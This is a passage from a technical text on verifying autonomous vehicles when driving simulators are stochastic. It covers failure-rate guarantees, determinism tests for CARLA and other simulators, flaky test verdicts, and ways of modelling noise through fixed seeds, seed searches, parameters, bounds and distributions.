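Noise also breaks the tool's shortcut of drawing starting states only from the boundary of the initial set. For the noise-free car, the runs from −0.5 m and 0.5 m enclose the run from the lane centre. With noise, the starting positions have almost no effect after 20 steps. Each of the three runs is then equally likely to be in the middle, so two times out of three the run from the lane centre lies outside the range between the other two.

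### An error rate of 1% changes its meaning

With a deterministic simulator, a given starting state always ends up on the same side of the estimated set's boundary at a given time. An error rate of 1% at that time means that 1% of starting states, weighted by the analyst's sampling distribution, end up outside the set. One more simulation shows whether a particular starting state is among them. With a stochastic simulator, each starting state has its own probability of ending up outside, and the error rate is the average of these probabilities.

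Two systems can have the same average failure rate but very different rates from a particular starting place. Suppose a car can start in any of 100 equally likely places. From 99 of them, it leaves the estimated set in one run out of 1,000. From the last, perhaps a depot exit with a poor view, it leaves the set in half of its runs. The average is (99 × 0.001 + 0.5)/100, or about 0.6%, so this car meets a PAC requirement of 1%. A car that leaves the set in 0.6% of runs from every place also meets it. The difference matters for a vehicle that starts at that depot every morning, because the first car would leave the set in about half of those runs and the second in about 0.6%.

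If each run in a test has a newly drawn start, these two cars are indistinguishable, however many runs the test contains. Each run of either car fails with probability 0.6%, independently of the others, so the number of failures has the same distribution for both.

The average failure probability limits how common bad starts can be. If the average is ε, at most a share ε/p of starts can have a failure probability of p or more. For example, if the average is 0.6%, at most 1.2% of starts can have a failure probability of 50% or more. To assess a particular start, the analyst has to simulate it repeatedly. If 299 runs produce no failure, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability from that start is below 1%. Doing this for each of the 100 starts takes 29,900 runs.

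Noise also rules out one way to infer geometric coverage from probability. *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* gives conditions under which a set that misses little probability must also come close to every reachable state. Roughly, the initial set has no thin spikes, the sampling undersamples no part of it, and the rates of change satisfy a Lipschitz limit L. Every neighbourhood of a reachable state then has a certain minimum probability, so enough samples will hit it.

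Estimating the reachable states from simulations takes many runs even for deterministic systems. With four state variables, a duration of 1/L and a required accuracy of a tenth of the initial set's radius, the paper's lower bound is about 39,000 runs for 95% confidence. With fewer runs, any estimation method fails on some system that meets the conditions. For the lane-keeping car with normally distributed noise, no number of runs is enough. The car can reach every offset with some tiny probability, so any bounded estimate leaves out reachable states that are arbitrarily far away.

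### "Safe" and "unsafe" verdicts

The proof that the noise-free car stays in its lane is correct, but it does not apply to the noisy car. The lane limit is 5.1 standard deviations from the centre, and the noisy car exceeds it at about one step in 3 million. With steps of 0.05 seconds, that is roughly once in 41 hours of driving. A fleet of 1,000 such cars would have a lane departure about every two and a half minutes. A verdict of "safe" omits this rate, which may or may not be acceptable.

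An "unsafe" verdict that DryVR bases on a tube no longer shows anything if the tube is wrong. But DryVR also quickly generates random runs and returns "unsafe" if one of them enters the unsafe set. Such a run is still evidence that the simulated system can fail, though it doesn't show how often, and the failure may not happen again when an engineer tries to study it.

To measure how often this happens with the driving system Apollo, Huai and colleagues took 658 simulated scenarios that had ended in a collision and ran each one nine more times. Each round reproduced between 564 and 598 of the collisions, but only 471 (71.6%) recurred in all nine rounds. In the scenario where the car sometimes cut in front of a waiting vehicle, it avoided the collision in 16 of 20 simulations.

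A collision that occurs in only 4 of 20 simulations is hard to reproduce. If its true probability is 20%, an engineer needs 14 repeats to have a 95% chance of seeing it again. Testing a repair also takes 14 runs. A single clean run is weak evidence that the repair worked, since the unrepaired software would have produced one 80% of the time.

Repeated runs of the same scenario can also fail in different ways. Osikowicz and colleagues ran each of 220 CARLA scenarios ten times and found three or more different outcomes in 46 of them. They counted two outcomes as different if the numbers of safety violations differed. In one scenario, a background car sometimes pulled ahead before cutting in, which caused a severe collision and stopped the tested car. In other runs, the background car stayed behind and cut in later, and the tested car recovered from a milder collision and completed its route.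 All 220 scenarios showed some variation between runs, yet 124 had the same outcome in all ten, so identical outcomes don't show that a simulator is deterministic.

Stochastic simulators also make automatic debugging less reliable. Delta debugging shortens a failing test by removing parts of it and checking whether the failure remains. The usual version runs each shortened test once, so if the failure occurs in 20% of runs, it wrongly rejects a good shortening four times out of five. Valle and colleagues replace the single run with repeated runs and a statistical comparison, and postpone some of the repeats because simulations are slow. In trials on a lift-control system, a mobile robot and a robot arm, the shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals, apparently because the removed parts had added random variation.

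### Bounds at single times do not cover whole runs

Late in a run, the lane-keeping car has a 99% probability of being within 0.43 m of the lane centre at any given step, but most runs of 1,000 steps leave this band at least once. Offsets ten steps apart are almost independent, with a correlation of 0.11, so taking every tenth step gives 100 nearly independent offsets. The probability that at least one of them is outside the band is about 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The share of runs that leave the band is higher still, because the car can also leave it at the steps in between.

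The distinction hardly matters for this car without noise. Its offset shrinks at every step, so a run that starts inside the band stays inside. Noise can push the car out of the band at any step.

Several of the results above apply only at a single time. NeuReach's error rate refers to one randomly chosen moment, and the bound by Pham and colleagues limits the average squared gap between two runs at one time. Pham and colleagues point out that the standard argument for a stronger result does not work here. If the noise fades as a system approaches its resting point, that argument limits how far the system will ever stray from then on. But two runs with independent noise keep receiving fresh disturbances even when they are very close together, so the argument does not apply to the gap between them.

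### What still holds

A plain sampling test remains valid. Dietrich and colleagues define their reachable sets over starting states and disturbances together and draw both at random. In the holdout method, one of the three they compare, the analyst fixes a candidate set, simulates M new runs and counts the k that violate it. The largest error rate e that is still compatible with this count, at confidence 1 − δ, is the largest e for which

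P(at most k violations in M runs) ≥ δ

where each run violates the set with probability e. With 1,000 runs, 3 violations and δ = 0.05, the error rate is below 0.78%. Nothing in this argument requires two runs from the same start to agree. Each run counts as one toss of a coin, and it doesn't matter whether the starting state or the noise decided the toss.

The analyst can count a run as a violation if it leaves the set at any recorded time. The guarantee then covers the whole run, but only at the recorded times. It is still averaged over starting states, so it can hold even when violations are likely from some of them.

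The candidate set can come from any source, including a DryVR fit that is invalid as a proof, as long as it stays fixed during the test. For NeuReach, the central run has to be simulated once and stored, because simulating it again for each query would change the centre and therefore the set.

Trying several sets until one passes also breaks the guarantee. Suppose an analyst has 20 candidate sets, each with a true error rate of 1%, and tests each on 299 new runs. The chance that at least one set passes without a violation is about 64%, although each test has 95% confidence. Dividing δ by 20 restores the guarantee but raises the required number of runs per set to 597.

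The runs must also be independent and come from the same distribution as the runs the guarantee covers. Accidental variation in a simulator can violate these conditions, because it may depend on how busy the computer is. Runs from a quiet weekend are then weak evidence about runs on a busy Monday, and a real car has no such background load.

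## Testing whether a simulator is deterministic

An analyst can test a simulator for determinism by running one scenario many times and comparing the runs. Chance and colleagues developed a procedure for this while measuring how much CARLA's results vary between runs. The version below changes their measure in step 3 and adds steps 2 and 6, which matter for proofs.

1. Fix every setting of the simulator and the computer, and note the hardware and software versions.
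2. Run one scenario twice and compare the full logs byte by byte. Any difference in the recorded states shows that the simulator is not deterministic under these settings.
3. Repeat the scenario many more times. At each recorded moment, find the largest difference between any two runs in the position of each vehicle and pedestrian, and in any other quantity the proof uses.
4. Compare the largest of these differences with a tolerance drawn from the safety property.
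5. Repeat the test while other programs keep the processor and graphics card busy, and again with a scenario that contains a collision.
6. Repeat the test with the driving software in the loop.

### Causes and settings

Most of the work in step 1 is finding the settings. The table lists the main causes of accidental variation and what an analyst can do about each.

| Cause | How it changes a run | What to do |
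|---|---|---|
| Variable time step | The physics takes longer or shorter steps, depending on how busy the computer is | Set a fixed step, such as 0.05 s |
| Real-time communication | Sensor data or commands arrive a step earlier or later | Use synchronous mode, in which the simulator waits for the driving software |
| Random numbers | Traffic, pedestrians, weather or sensor noise differ | Set a seed in every program that draws random numbers |
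| Thread order | Parallel tasks finish in a different order | Close other programs and give the simulator a higher priority |
| GPU execution | Many cores combine their results in a different order | Keep to one GPU model, and choose deterministic routines where they exist |
| Navigation | Two routes tie and the program picks a different one | Fix the navigation map and the rule for ties |
| Leftover state | A run starts with data from the previous one | Reinitialise the simulator before every run |

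Small timing errors can have large effects. A car at 50 km/h covers 0.69 m in one 0.05-second step, so if its braking command arrives one step late, it stops 0.69 m further on.

Rounding alone doesn't belong in the table, because rounding error varies only if something else changes the order of the additions. A computer that adds 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 in that order always gets 0.6000000000000001, but it gets 0.6 if it adds 0.2 and 0.3 first.

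Navigation is a less obvious cause of nondeterminism. Pedestrians in CARLA find their way with A*, a search algorithm that repeatedly extends the most promising partial route and must break ties when two look equally good. Chance and colleagues conclude from the documentation and source code that CARLA breaks these ties repeatably. But the choice depends on the order in which the program stored the routes, and an unnoticed change elsewhere in the software can alter that order.

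State left over from an earlier scenario is also easy to overlook. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) followed MetaDrive's guide for running several scenarios in a row and found that the simulator did not initialise properly between them. Their results became repeatable once they reinitialised it before each scenario.

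Setting a seed may not control all the random numbers. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), pedestrians in CARLA move randomly even when the seed stays the same. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), Amini, Naseri and Nejati noticed that CARLA and BeamNG, another driving simulator, add noise to every camera image. They suspect that this noise contributes to the variation they measured.

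### Measuring the variation

The average difference between runs is a poor measure of determinism, because a few deviating runs hardly change it. In an early test with the Unreal Engine, the game engine behind CARLA, Chance and colleagues repeated a simulation 1,000 times. Positions agreed almost perfectly in 997 runs and deviated by about 10 cm or more in the other three. If those three runs were off by exactly 10 cm, the average deviation would be only about 0.03 cm.

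Chance and colleagues therefore report the largest deviation over all vehicles, pedestrians and times. However, each of these is a standard deviation over the repeated runs, which can hide an error that occurs in only a few runs. If three runs in 1,000 are off by 10 cm, the standard deviation is 0.55 cm, and the simulator would pass their tolerance of 1 cm. The largest difference between any two runs would be 10 cm.

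They chose 1 cm because a tolerance of 1 m could not separate a collision from a near miss, while a trillionth of a metre would flag harmless numerical noise. An analyst can also derive the tolerance from the safety margin. Suppose two cars must stay 2 m apart and the smallest gap in a simulated run is 2.3 m. The margin is 0.3 m. Since both cars' positions can vary, each must vary by less than 0.15 m for the verdict to hold in every repeat.

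Such a tolerance is enough for a test that only checks whether a given run is safe. Methods such as DryVR, which learn from the distance between neighbouring runs, need a much smaller tolerance because those runs may start only millimetres apart.

### How many repeats

If 3 in 1,000 runs deviate, the chance that none of 20 runs deviates is 0.997^20, or 94%. With 100 runs, it is still 74%. An analyst needs 998 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one deviation.

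This number is uncertain because three events are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 0.06% to 0.9%, and at the lower end the analyst would need about 4,800 runs. If 1,000 runs all give identical results, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.3% of runs deviate, but only for that scenario, computer and load.

Chance and colleagues recommend increasing the number of repeats in powers of ten until the analyst is confident that the deviation will stay within the tolerance. This is practical for their scenarios, which last 10 to 20 seconds of simulated time, but 1,000 repeats of a scenario that takes five minutes to run would take 83 hours.

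Osikowicz and colleagues suggest a shorter check that runs at least 30 random scenarios 10 times each. At five minutes per run, the minimum takes 25 hours. This check covers more kinds of traffic and finds common variation quickly. But if each run has a 3 in 1,000 chance of deviating, whatever the scenario, there is a 41% chance that none of the 300 runs will deviate.

### CARLA in 2021

Chance and colleagues applied their procedure to CARLA 0.9.6, which is now several years old. They ran six T-junction scenarios 1,000 times each, in synchronous mode with a fixed time step. Other programs put an artificial load of up to 95% on the processor and graphics card. The table gives the largest standard deviation of any position, first for all the data and then for only the runs at up to 75% load, with post-collision data removed.

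| Scenario | All data | Load up to 75%, before any collision |
|---|---|---|
| Two vehicles, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two vehicles that collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two vehicles and a pedestrian, one vehicle hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, no collision | practically zero | practically zero |
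| Two pedestrians who collide | practically zero | practically zero |

Collisions had the largest effect. In the scenario with the 59 cm deviation, a car hit a pedestrian after about 6 seconds, and its path then varied widely between runs. About 5 seconds later, the path of the other car, which had not been in the collision, also began to vary. An analyst who discards data after a collision should therefore discard it for every vehicle in the scene. This does not change the verdict if the safety property is "no collision", because the collision has already violated it. However, the analyst can then no longer study later events, such as whether a second car crashes into the first.

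Load mattered most when there was no collision. In the two scenarios where vehicles avoided each other and the pedestrian, the variation exceeded 1 cm only when the load was above 75%. Giving the simulator a higher priority than the other programs reduced the variation considerably at 75% load but did not remove it. Tying the simulator to a single processor core reduced it by only 2%, and the Unreal Engine's options for more deterministic behaviour made no significant difference.

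With both restrictions, every scenario met the 1 cm tolerance, one of them by only 0.02 cm. The tolerance applies to the standard deviation of position, so individual runs can be more than 1 cm from the average. In the scenario with the 0.02 cm margin, about three runs in ten would be that far off at the moment when positions varied most, if they were normally distributed. The 75% limit applies to one computer, and anyone using different hardware has to find their own.

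The pedestrians in this study were the most repeatable part of the simulation, whereas *Using Causal Inference* describes CARLA's pedestrians as completely random. The two accounts probably differ because Chance and colleagues made their pedestrians follow fixed waypoints. The cars also followed fixed waypoints, and no driving software reacted to events. The study therefore shows how much the simulator varies by itself, but not how much a driving system amplifies this variation.

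### Verdicts that change

Amini and colleagues ran tests with driving systems in the loop. They generated 1,000 random tests for each of four setups and 100 for a fifth, which was slow to simulate, and ran every test ten times. They ran both simulators in synchronous mode and, in CARLA, fixed the traffic lights' starting states, the seeds and the types of the other vehicles. For each safety requirement, the table shows the percentage of tests that passed in some runs and failed in others.

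| Setup | Keep to the lane | Keep away from vehicles | Keep away from fixed objects | Reach the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA with its built-in driver | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| CARLA with Pylot, a modular driving system | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| CARLA with Transfuser, a single neural network | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG with its built-in driver | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |
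| BeamNG with the same driver on an empty one-lane road | 0.9% | – | – | – |

The last two rows cover the same simulator and driver, but the share of lane-keeping verdicts that change falls from 66.9% to 0.9% when the road is simple and empty. Testing on an easy road can therefore make a simulator look far more repeatable than it will be in traffic.

Amini and colleagues also conclude that test verdicts are steadier for modular driving systems than for single neural networks, and steadier in CARLA than in BeamNG. The evidence for both conclusions is limited. Transfuser did much worse than Pylot at keeping to the lane but slightly better at keeping away from vehicles, and its figures come from only 100 tests. The comparison of the simulators uses a different built-in driver in each, so it can't separate variation caused by the simulator from variation caused by the driver.

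Changing verdicts do not always come from obvious glitches that a tester can throw away. Two of the researchers watched videos of 40 tests with changing verdicts in CARLA, each run ten times, and found only one that broke the laws of physics, where the streets disappeared and the car was no longer on the ground. In the other 39, the car sometimes spun around, hit another vehicle or failed to start when the light turned green. Amini and colleagues argue that testers should investigate these runs because they may show real faults in the driving system.

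Running each test only once also misses failures. Across 1,000 random tests of Pylot, single runs found 19 in which the car came too close to another vehicle. With ten runs per test, the number rose to 66.

To reduce the number of repeated runs, Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to predict from a single run whether a test's results will vary. For Pylot, 92% of the tests the classifier flagged did vary, but it missed 24% of the tests that varied. It can therefore help testers decide which tests to repeat first, but it can't establish that the tests it doesn't flag are deterministic. It also needs new training data for each combination of simulator and driving system.

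Osikowicz and colleagues studied CARLA 0.9.10.1 with TransFuser++, a later relative of Transfuser. They divided the routes of a standard benchmark into 128 scenarios, ran each ten times and counted violations of eight requirements, such as avoiding collisions and stopping at red lights. The counts differed between runs in 40 scenarios, or 31.3%. The share of scenarios that passed in some runs and failed in others may be lower, because a scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others fails every time but still counts as varying.

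The worst case was a measurement error. The car drove through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA's collision sensor reported between zero and five collisions. In another scenario, the driving itself changed between runs. When the car met a red car at a four-way stop, it sometimes passed safely, sometimes got stuck and sometimes crashed. Such cases are a reason to compare positions as well as verdicts, since positions show whether the cars moved differently or only the collision count changed.

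MetaDrive gave the same violation counts in all ten runs of 200 scenarios, and Osikowicz and colleagues confirmed that the vehicles' paths were also identical. This is compatible with their later study, in which the verdict changed at a rate of 3 in 1,000 scenarios. At that rate, a set of 200 scenarios would contain no changing verdict 55% of the time.

### Recent simulators and learned world models

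Accidental variation still appears to be a problem in CARLA. Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026), in *Beyond Infraction Scores*, ran the same scenario five times with the same seed and got two different outcomes, with driving scores of 53.7 and 32.2 out of 100. The runs matched exactly until a collision, after which the physics diverged. Chance and colleagues had found the same pattern, although Bulat and colleagues do not state which version of CARLA they used.

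Bulat and colleagues also tested a warehouse robot in Isaac Sim 5.1, Nvidia's robot simulator, and found that the simulator repeated its runs bit for bit on their setup. They used a single type of GPU and never combined results from different versions of the simulator. Analysts should take the same precautions, because a simulator that is deterministic on one setup may not be after an update or on another computer.

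Simulators that run many copies of a scene at once on a GPU can also be tested for whether the copies agree with each other. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven such simulators by rolling a steel ball down a ramp into a stack of 27 cubes. It compared 16 parallel copies within a run, and also ten separate runs, and found significant variation in both comparisons, though not in every simulator. ManiSkill and MJX were repeatable, with a reported spread of 0.000 cm, but they missed the cubes' measured real positions by an average of 2.52 cm and 3.97 cm respectively.

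Photorealistic simulators depend on GPUs even more. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) describes HUGSIM, which turns recordings of real drives into three-dimensional scenes that a driving system can move through. *VLG-Drive* (2026) traces the variation in HUGSIM's results to GPU calculations that shift the driving system's first plan by a few centimetres, a difference that grows as the simulation runs. A single scenario's score had a standard deviation of 12 points out of 100 on one GPU model and 16 points across GPU models, but the average over all the repeated scenarios moved by less than 1.5 points. The variation is therefore small enough for ranking driving systems by average score but too large for verifying a particular scenario.

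In a learned world model, a neural network replaces the simulator and generates the next camera images from the previous ones. Each piece of video is the basis for the next, so small errors accumulate. *Action Forcing* (2026) compares videos that one such network generated on different GPU hardware, with the same weights and seeds. A measure of the difference in average brightness or colour between the videos rose 30-fold, from 0.43 for the first piece to 13.08 for the eighth. Reproducing a run of such a model therefore requires the same hardware as well as the same seed, and a short test could easily miss the problem.

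### Finding the part that varies

If runs differ with the driving software in the loop, the cause may be the simulator, the driving software or the timing between them. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a hard-braking scenario in CARLA in which a rule-based driver produced identical speeds in three runs, while the speeds of a driver trained by reinforcement learning differed substantially. The learned driver may have varied by itself or amplified tiny differences in its input. Three identical runs are also weak evidence that the rule-based driver's runs always repeat exactly, since they are compatible at 95% confidence with a deviation rate of up to 63%.

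Two replays can separate these possibilities. The analyst first feeds one recorded sequence of sensor data to the driving software several times. If the software's commands differ between runs, the software is a source of variation. The analyst then sends one recorded sequence of commands to the simulator several times, without the driving software. If the car's path or the sensor data differ, the simulator is a source of variation. The analyst should compare the sensor data as well as the path because, as *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Four End-to-End AI Autopilots* (2025) notes, CARLA can produce different sensor data for the same state. If both replays give identical results every time, the likely cause is the timing of messages between the two programs, as in the work of Huai and colleagues on Apollo.

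When an analyst can't remove the variation, delta debugging with repeated runs can still help find out why a failure occurs. In one example from Valle and colleagues, a small rover leaves its track at waypoint 17 of 20. Their program restarts the rover at waypoint 9 and checks whether it still leaves the track, then tries waypoint 13, and so on. By default, they first run the original test 30 times and group the failures by type, so that a shortened test counts only if it reproduces the failure under study. On two of three rover circuits, the shortened tests from their faster method reproduced that failure in a median of 100% of runs, and on the third in more than 80%. But the repeats are slow, and when they tried 50 instead of 30, shortening a single test could take more than 24 hours.

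### Running several simulators together

A failure may also come from a quirk of one simulator. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) give an example in which the same lane-keeping system, on a 70-metre road with three curves, stays in its lane in one simulator but leaves it in two others. Their method runs every test in two simulators and steers the search towards tests that fail in both. On average, 70% of the failures it found held across simulators, compared with 47% when the search used one simulator.

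Comparing results from two simulators helps a tester decide which failures to investigate first, but it doesn't establish that either simulator is deterministic. The two can agree on a single run each even if both vary from run to run. They can also share a flaw, and a failure that appears in only one of them may still happen on the road. If a proof relies on runs from both simulators, the analyst has to test each one separately for determinism.

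## Choosing how to treat the randomness

Once an analyst knows that a simulator is stochastic, they must decide how to treat the randomness in the proof. They can fix the seed, describe the random behaviour with a few extra inputs, allow any noise within stated limits, or give the noise a probability distribution. This choice determines which guarantee is possible. For the lane-keeping car, the same noise can lead to a proof of safety, a failed proof or a failure rate, depending on how the analyst treats it.

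### Fixing the seed

Fixing the seed gives every run of the lane-keeping car the same noise, which cancels in the difference between two runs, so the methods that need a discrepancy function work again. The run from the lane centre now wanders from side to side, but runs that start within half a metre of the centre soon follow almost the same path. One run is therefore enough to prove that the noise from this seed never pushes the car out of its lane from any start in that range. However, *Analysis of Discrete and Hybrid Stochastic Systems by Nonlinear Contraction Theory* (2008) points out that two runs of a real system typically experience different disturbances.

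The noise cancels completely only because the car's equation adds it to the offset. In *Continuous-Time Stochastic Contraction Induced by Common White Noise*, Koo, Lee and Shim (2026) analyze a case where the noise is proportional to the state. Some noise then remains in the gap between runs, and the average squared gap shrinks only if the runs would converge without noise at a rate above β²/2, where β is the noise intensity. A lane detector whose errors grow with the offset would also leave noise in the gap. DryVR's constants K and γ would then differ from seed to seed, so a bound learned with one seed could be wrong for another. Shared noise can also pull together runs that would not converge without it, so convergence under a fixed seed is not evidence that the noise-free system converges.

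Fixing the seed can also fail when a small change alters how many random numbers the simulator draws. Suppose it draws one for every lidar point. If a car starts a few centimetres further left in a second run and its lidar picks up one extra point, every later draw shifts by one place, and the two runs then receive unrelated noise despite having the same seed. A programmer can keep the shift from spreading by giving each source of randomness its own generator and reseeding it at every time step.

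An analyst can extend this approach by repeating the proof for many random seeds. If 299 seeds are all proved safe over the whole initial set, the analyst can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of noise sequences have any unsafe start. The failure probability is then below 1% from every start, including the difficult depot exit that an average over starts can hide. At 20 runs per proof, this takes 5,980 runs, compared with 29,900 for testing 100 starts one by one. However, all 299 proofs need a valid discrepancy function, and if DryVR learned these functions from runs, each proof depends on its own statistical assumption.

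### Searching over seeds

Seeds can also be the inputs to a search for failures. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that gives the simulator a new seed at every time step and looks for the sequence of seeds that leads to the most likely failure. The program earns a reward for reaching a failure and loses points for unlikely disturbances. If a run ends without a failure, it also loses points in proportion to how far the run was from one. The program can't read the simulator's internal state, so it labels each state with the seeds that led there and returns to it by replaying them.

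The search was tested on a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. In 18 of 100 simulated encounters between two aircraft, it found a near mid-air collision, defined as a separation of less than 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally. Ordinary random simulation found none in the same computing time. With three aircraft, the search found near mid-air collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In some of these, each aircraft received conflicting messages from the other two, all three got the same instruction, and they closed in on each other without gaining any vertical separation.

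For the 82 two-aircraft encounters without a failure, Lee and colleagues say it is uncertain whether a near-collision was impossible or the search missed one. A miss is plausible, because the search found more failures when it had more computing time. The 18% is also not a failure probability, because the starting positions came from a distribution of encounters that were already likely to go wrong, and the program then chose disturbances to make them worse.

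Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026) also state in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* that a search of this kind gives no formal proof of correctness. They test a ship's collision-avoidance system by steering other ships into its path. An earlier version of the method, with a single attacking ship, found only near-collisions. The new version steers several ships to produce collision scenarios, and it uses a neural network with memory because part of the simulator's state is hidden.

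Replaying seeds works only if all randomness comes from the seeded generators. Lee and colleagues assume this, and *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) likewise treats the simulator as deterministic once the search has chosen its random elements. The sources of randomness differ across the three systems in the debugging study by Valle and colleagues. The lift controller uses a randomised optimisation algorithm and the robot arm turns sampled noise into movements, so reusing a seed could in principle reproduce the behaviour of both. The rover varies mainly because of message delays and fluctuating computing times, which seeds do not control.

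### Describing behaviour with parameters

A seed's number has no meaning of its own. Seeds 7 and 8 may produce a cautious driver and a reckless one, and an analyst can infer nothing from them about seed 9. A reaction time is a much more useful input, because the analyst can give it a range and expect similar values to have similar effects.

The emergency-braking study by Fan and colleagues treats reaction time and starting gap in this way, with 170 combinations of intervals. For gaps of 40 to 41 metres and reaction times of 2.3 to 2.4 seconds, the worst collision speed is 17.5 metres per second. To calculate the expected speed from all the combinations, Fan and colleagues assume that gap and reaction time are independent, which is wrong if drivers who follow closely are also more alert.

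The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters. With ten intervals per parameter, two parameters give 100 combinations and six give a million. A reaction time adds only one parameter because it is a single number for the whole run, but the lane-keeping car's noise takes two new values at every step, so a run of 1,000 steps would need 2,000 parameters.

In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) justify a deterministic model of traffic by arguing that an analyst can make a randomly behaving road user deterministic by specifying parameters such as how aggressively it drives and which way it turns. They also assume that the simulator can be made deterministic and that the perception module always gives the same output for the same state, which they define to include the camera images and lidar readings.

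These assumptions leave out a good deal:

- A driver may do something that the parameters don't describe, such as starting a turn and then changing their mind.
- Sensor noise disappears, because the next images and lidar readings follow exactly from the previous state and the car's action.
- Accidental variation disappears too. For this assumption they cite Chance and colleagues, who kept CARLA within a 1 cm tolerance only at moderate computer load and before any collision.

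Sadeghi and colleagues computed the other cars' paths once and replayed them, partly to avoid variation in the simulator. The other cars therefore never reacted to the car under test. This made very little difference in their scenarios, which involved little interaction, but it would matter if the car under test were merging into dense traffic.

Sadeghi and colleagues then turned perception errors into inputs too. At each step, their program could shift or rotate another car's perceived position, or delete the car. They had already tuned the driving system until 100 random samples of typical perception errors caused no collision in any scenario, but the search still found errors that caused collisions. In a left turn across traffic, one missed detection alongside 389 successful ones, with an average position error of 6 cm, was enough. This is consistent with the earlier 100 clean samples,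 which at 95% confidence still allow a failure probability of up to 3%. The search does not measure how likely such failures are, and Sadeghi and colleagues acknowledge that they could not compute the total probability.

### Bounding the noise

An analyst who can't describe the noise with a few numbers can allow it to take any value within limits at every step. For the lane-keeping car, a common choice would be three standard deviations, which gives 0.9 m for the perception error v and 0.24 m for the disturbance d. The controller passes on a fifth of v, so the noise can push the car sideways by at most 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.24 = 0.42 m per step. The controller removes a fifth of the offset at each step. The worst offset E is where the two balance:

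0.2 E = 0.42, so E = 0.42 / 0.2 = 2.1 m

The proof fails because the car can exceed the 0.85 m lane limit. Starting from the lane centre, it can be 0.42 m off centre after one step, 0.76 m after two and 1.02 m after three. Each step lasts 0.05 seconds, so in the worst case the car leaves its lane within 0.15 seconds.

This worst case has a probability of about 6 in a billion billion, because all six noise values in those three steps would have to be at or beyond their limits in the bad direction. But the limits are also too narrow. A normally distributed value lies more than three standard deviations from its mean 0.27% of the time, so with two values per step, one of them exceeds its limit about every nine seconds. Even if the worst offset had been 0.8 m, the proof would have held only until the first time a noise value exceeded its limit.

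Changing the limits doesn't help. To prove the car safe, the analyst would have to cut them to about 1.2 standard deviations, which each kind of noise exceeds at more than one step in five. Limits of about 4.6 standard deviations would hold throughout a 1,000-step run with 99% probability, according to a simple calculation that adds up the risks of all 2,000 values, but they raise the worst offset to 3.2 m. *Probabilistic Reachability of Discrete-Time Nonlinear Stochastic Systems* (Liu, Jafarpour and Chen, 2024) also reports that this technique becomes very conservative for high probabilities and long runs.

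Bounds work much better when something physical enforces them. The collision-avoidance systems that Lee and colleagues tested receive the other aircraft's altitude in steps of 25 feet. If the equipment rounds to the nearest step, the rounding error can't exceed 12.5 feet, whatever its distribution.

Other road users have physical limits too, but these limits alone are far too wide to be useful. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) points out that if every nearby driver might try to hit the car, an analysis of dense traffic will predict a collision every few seconds. Analysts therefore add traffic rules to the limits. *SanDRA* (2025), a system in which a language model chooses driving manoeuvres, checks them against every movement of other vehicles that its rules and models allow, so its guarantee covers only those movements. If the rules assume that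 nobody runs a red light and another driver does, a collision is possible even though the proof is correct. Such a proof may help to settle who is to blame, but a passenger's risk also depends on how often other drivers break the rules, which the proof does not measure.

### Giving the noise a distribution

If the analyst knows how likely different noise values are, a probabilistic reachable set can leave out extremely unlikely states. At any one late step, the lane-keeping car has a one-in-a-million chance of being more than 0.82 m from the lane centre. This bound is inside the lane, whereas the worst-case bound was 2.1 m. The worst-case bound is larger because the calculation has to assume that all the errors push the same way, while independent errors partly cancel.

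That makes the result sensitive to the assumption of independence. Suppose the perception error comes from a badly mounted camera and keeps one value for a whole drive, drawn from the same normal distribution. The controller then steers the car towards an offset of −v and holds it there. Averaged over many drives, the car is out of its lane at about 1% of steps, compared with one step in 3 million with independent errors. A histogram of perception errors from many drives would look the same, so the analyst also has to check how errors at successive steps are related. The worst-case calculation doesn't need this check, because its limits allow any pattern of errors over time.

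The analyst also needs a source for the distribution. *Probabilistic Reachable Set Estimation for Saturated Systems with Unbounded Additive Disturbances* (2025) notes that sampling-based methods need samples of the noise. A simulator can supply as many as the analyst wants, but its noise may differ from the noise on the road.

An analyst can treat some uncertain quantities as random and require the result to hold for every allowed value of the others. Liu and colleagues use a definition in which only the noise has a distribution, and the stated probability must hold for every starting state and every permitted input. A proof for a braking system could likewise cover every reaction time in a range while treating wind as random, so the analyst wouldn't have to guess how common slow drivers are.

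The analyst must also decide how to treat accidental variation. If it shifts the lane-keeping car by at most 1 cm per step, the analyst can add it to the bounded noise, which increases the worst-case offset by 0.01 / 0.2 = 0.05 m. This works only if the 1 cm limit always holds, which repeated runs can suggest but not prove. The table compares the options.

| Treatment | What the analyst must know | What the guarantee covers | When it misleads | Accidental variation it cannot capture |
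|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix the seed | Every random-number generator in the simulator and driving software | All starts, for one noise sequence | A reader takes it as a proof for all noise | Thread order, message timing and anything else outside the generators |
| Search over seeds | The same, and how likely each disturbance is | No guarantee, only examples of failure | A search that finds nothing passes for a proof | Timing changes that stop a failure from replaying |
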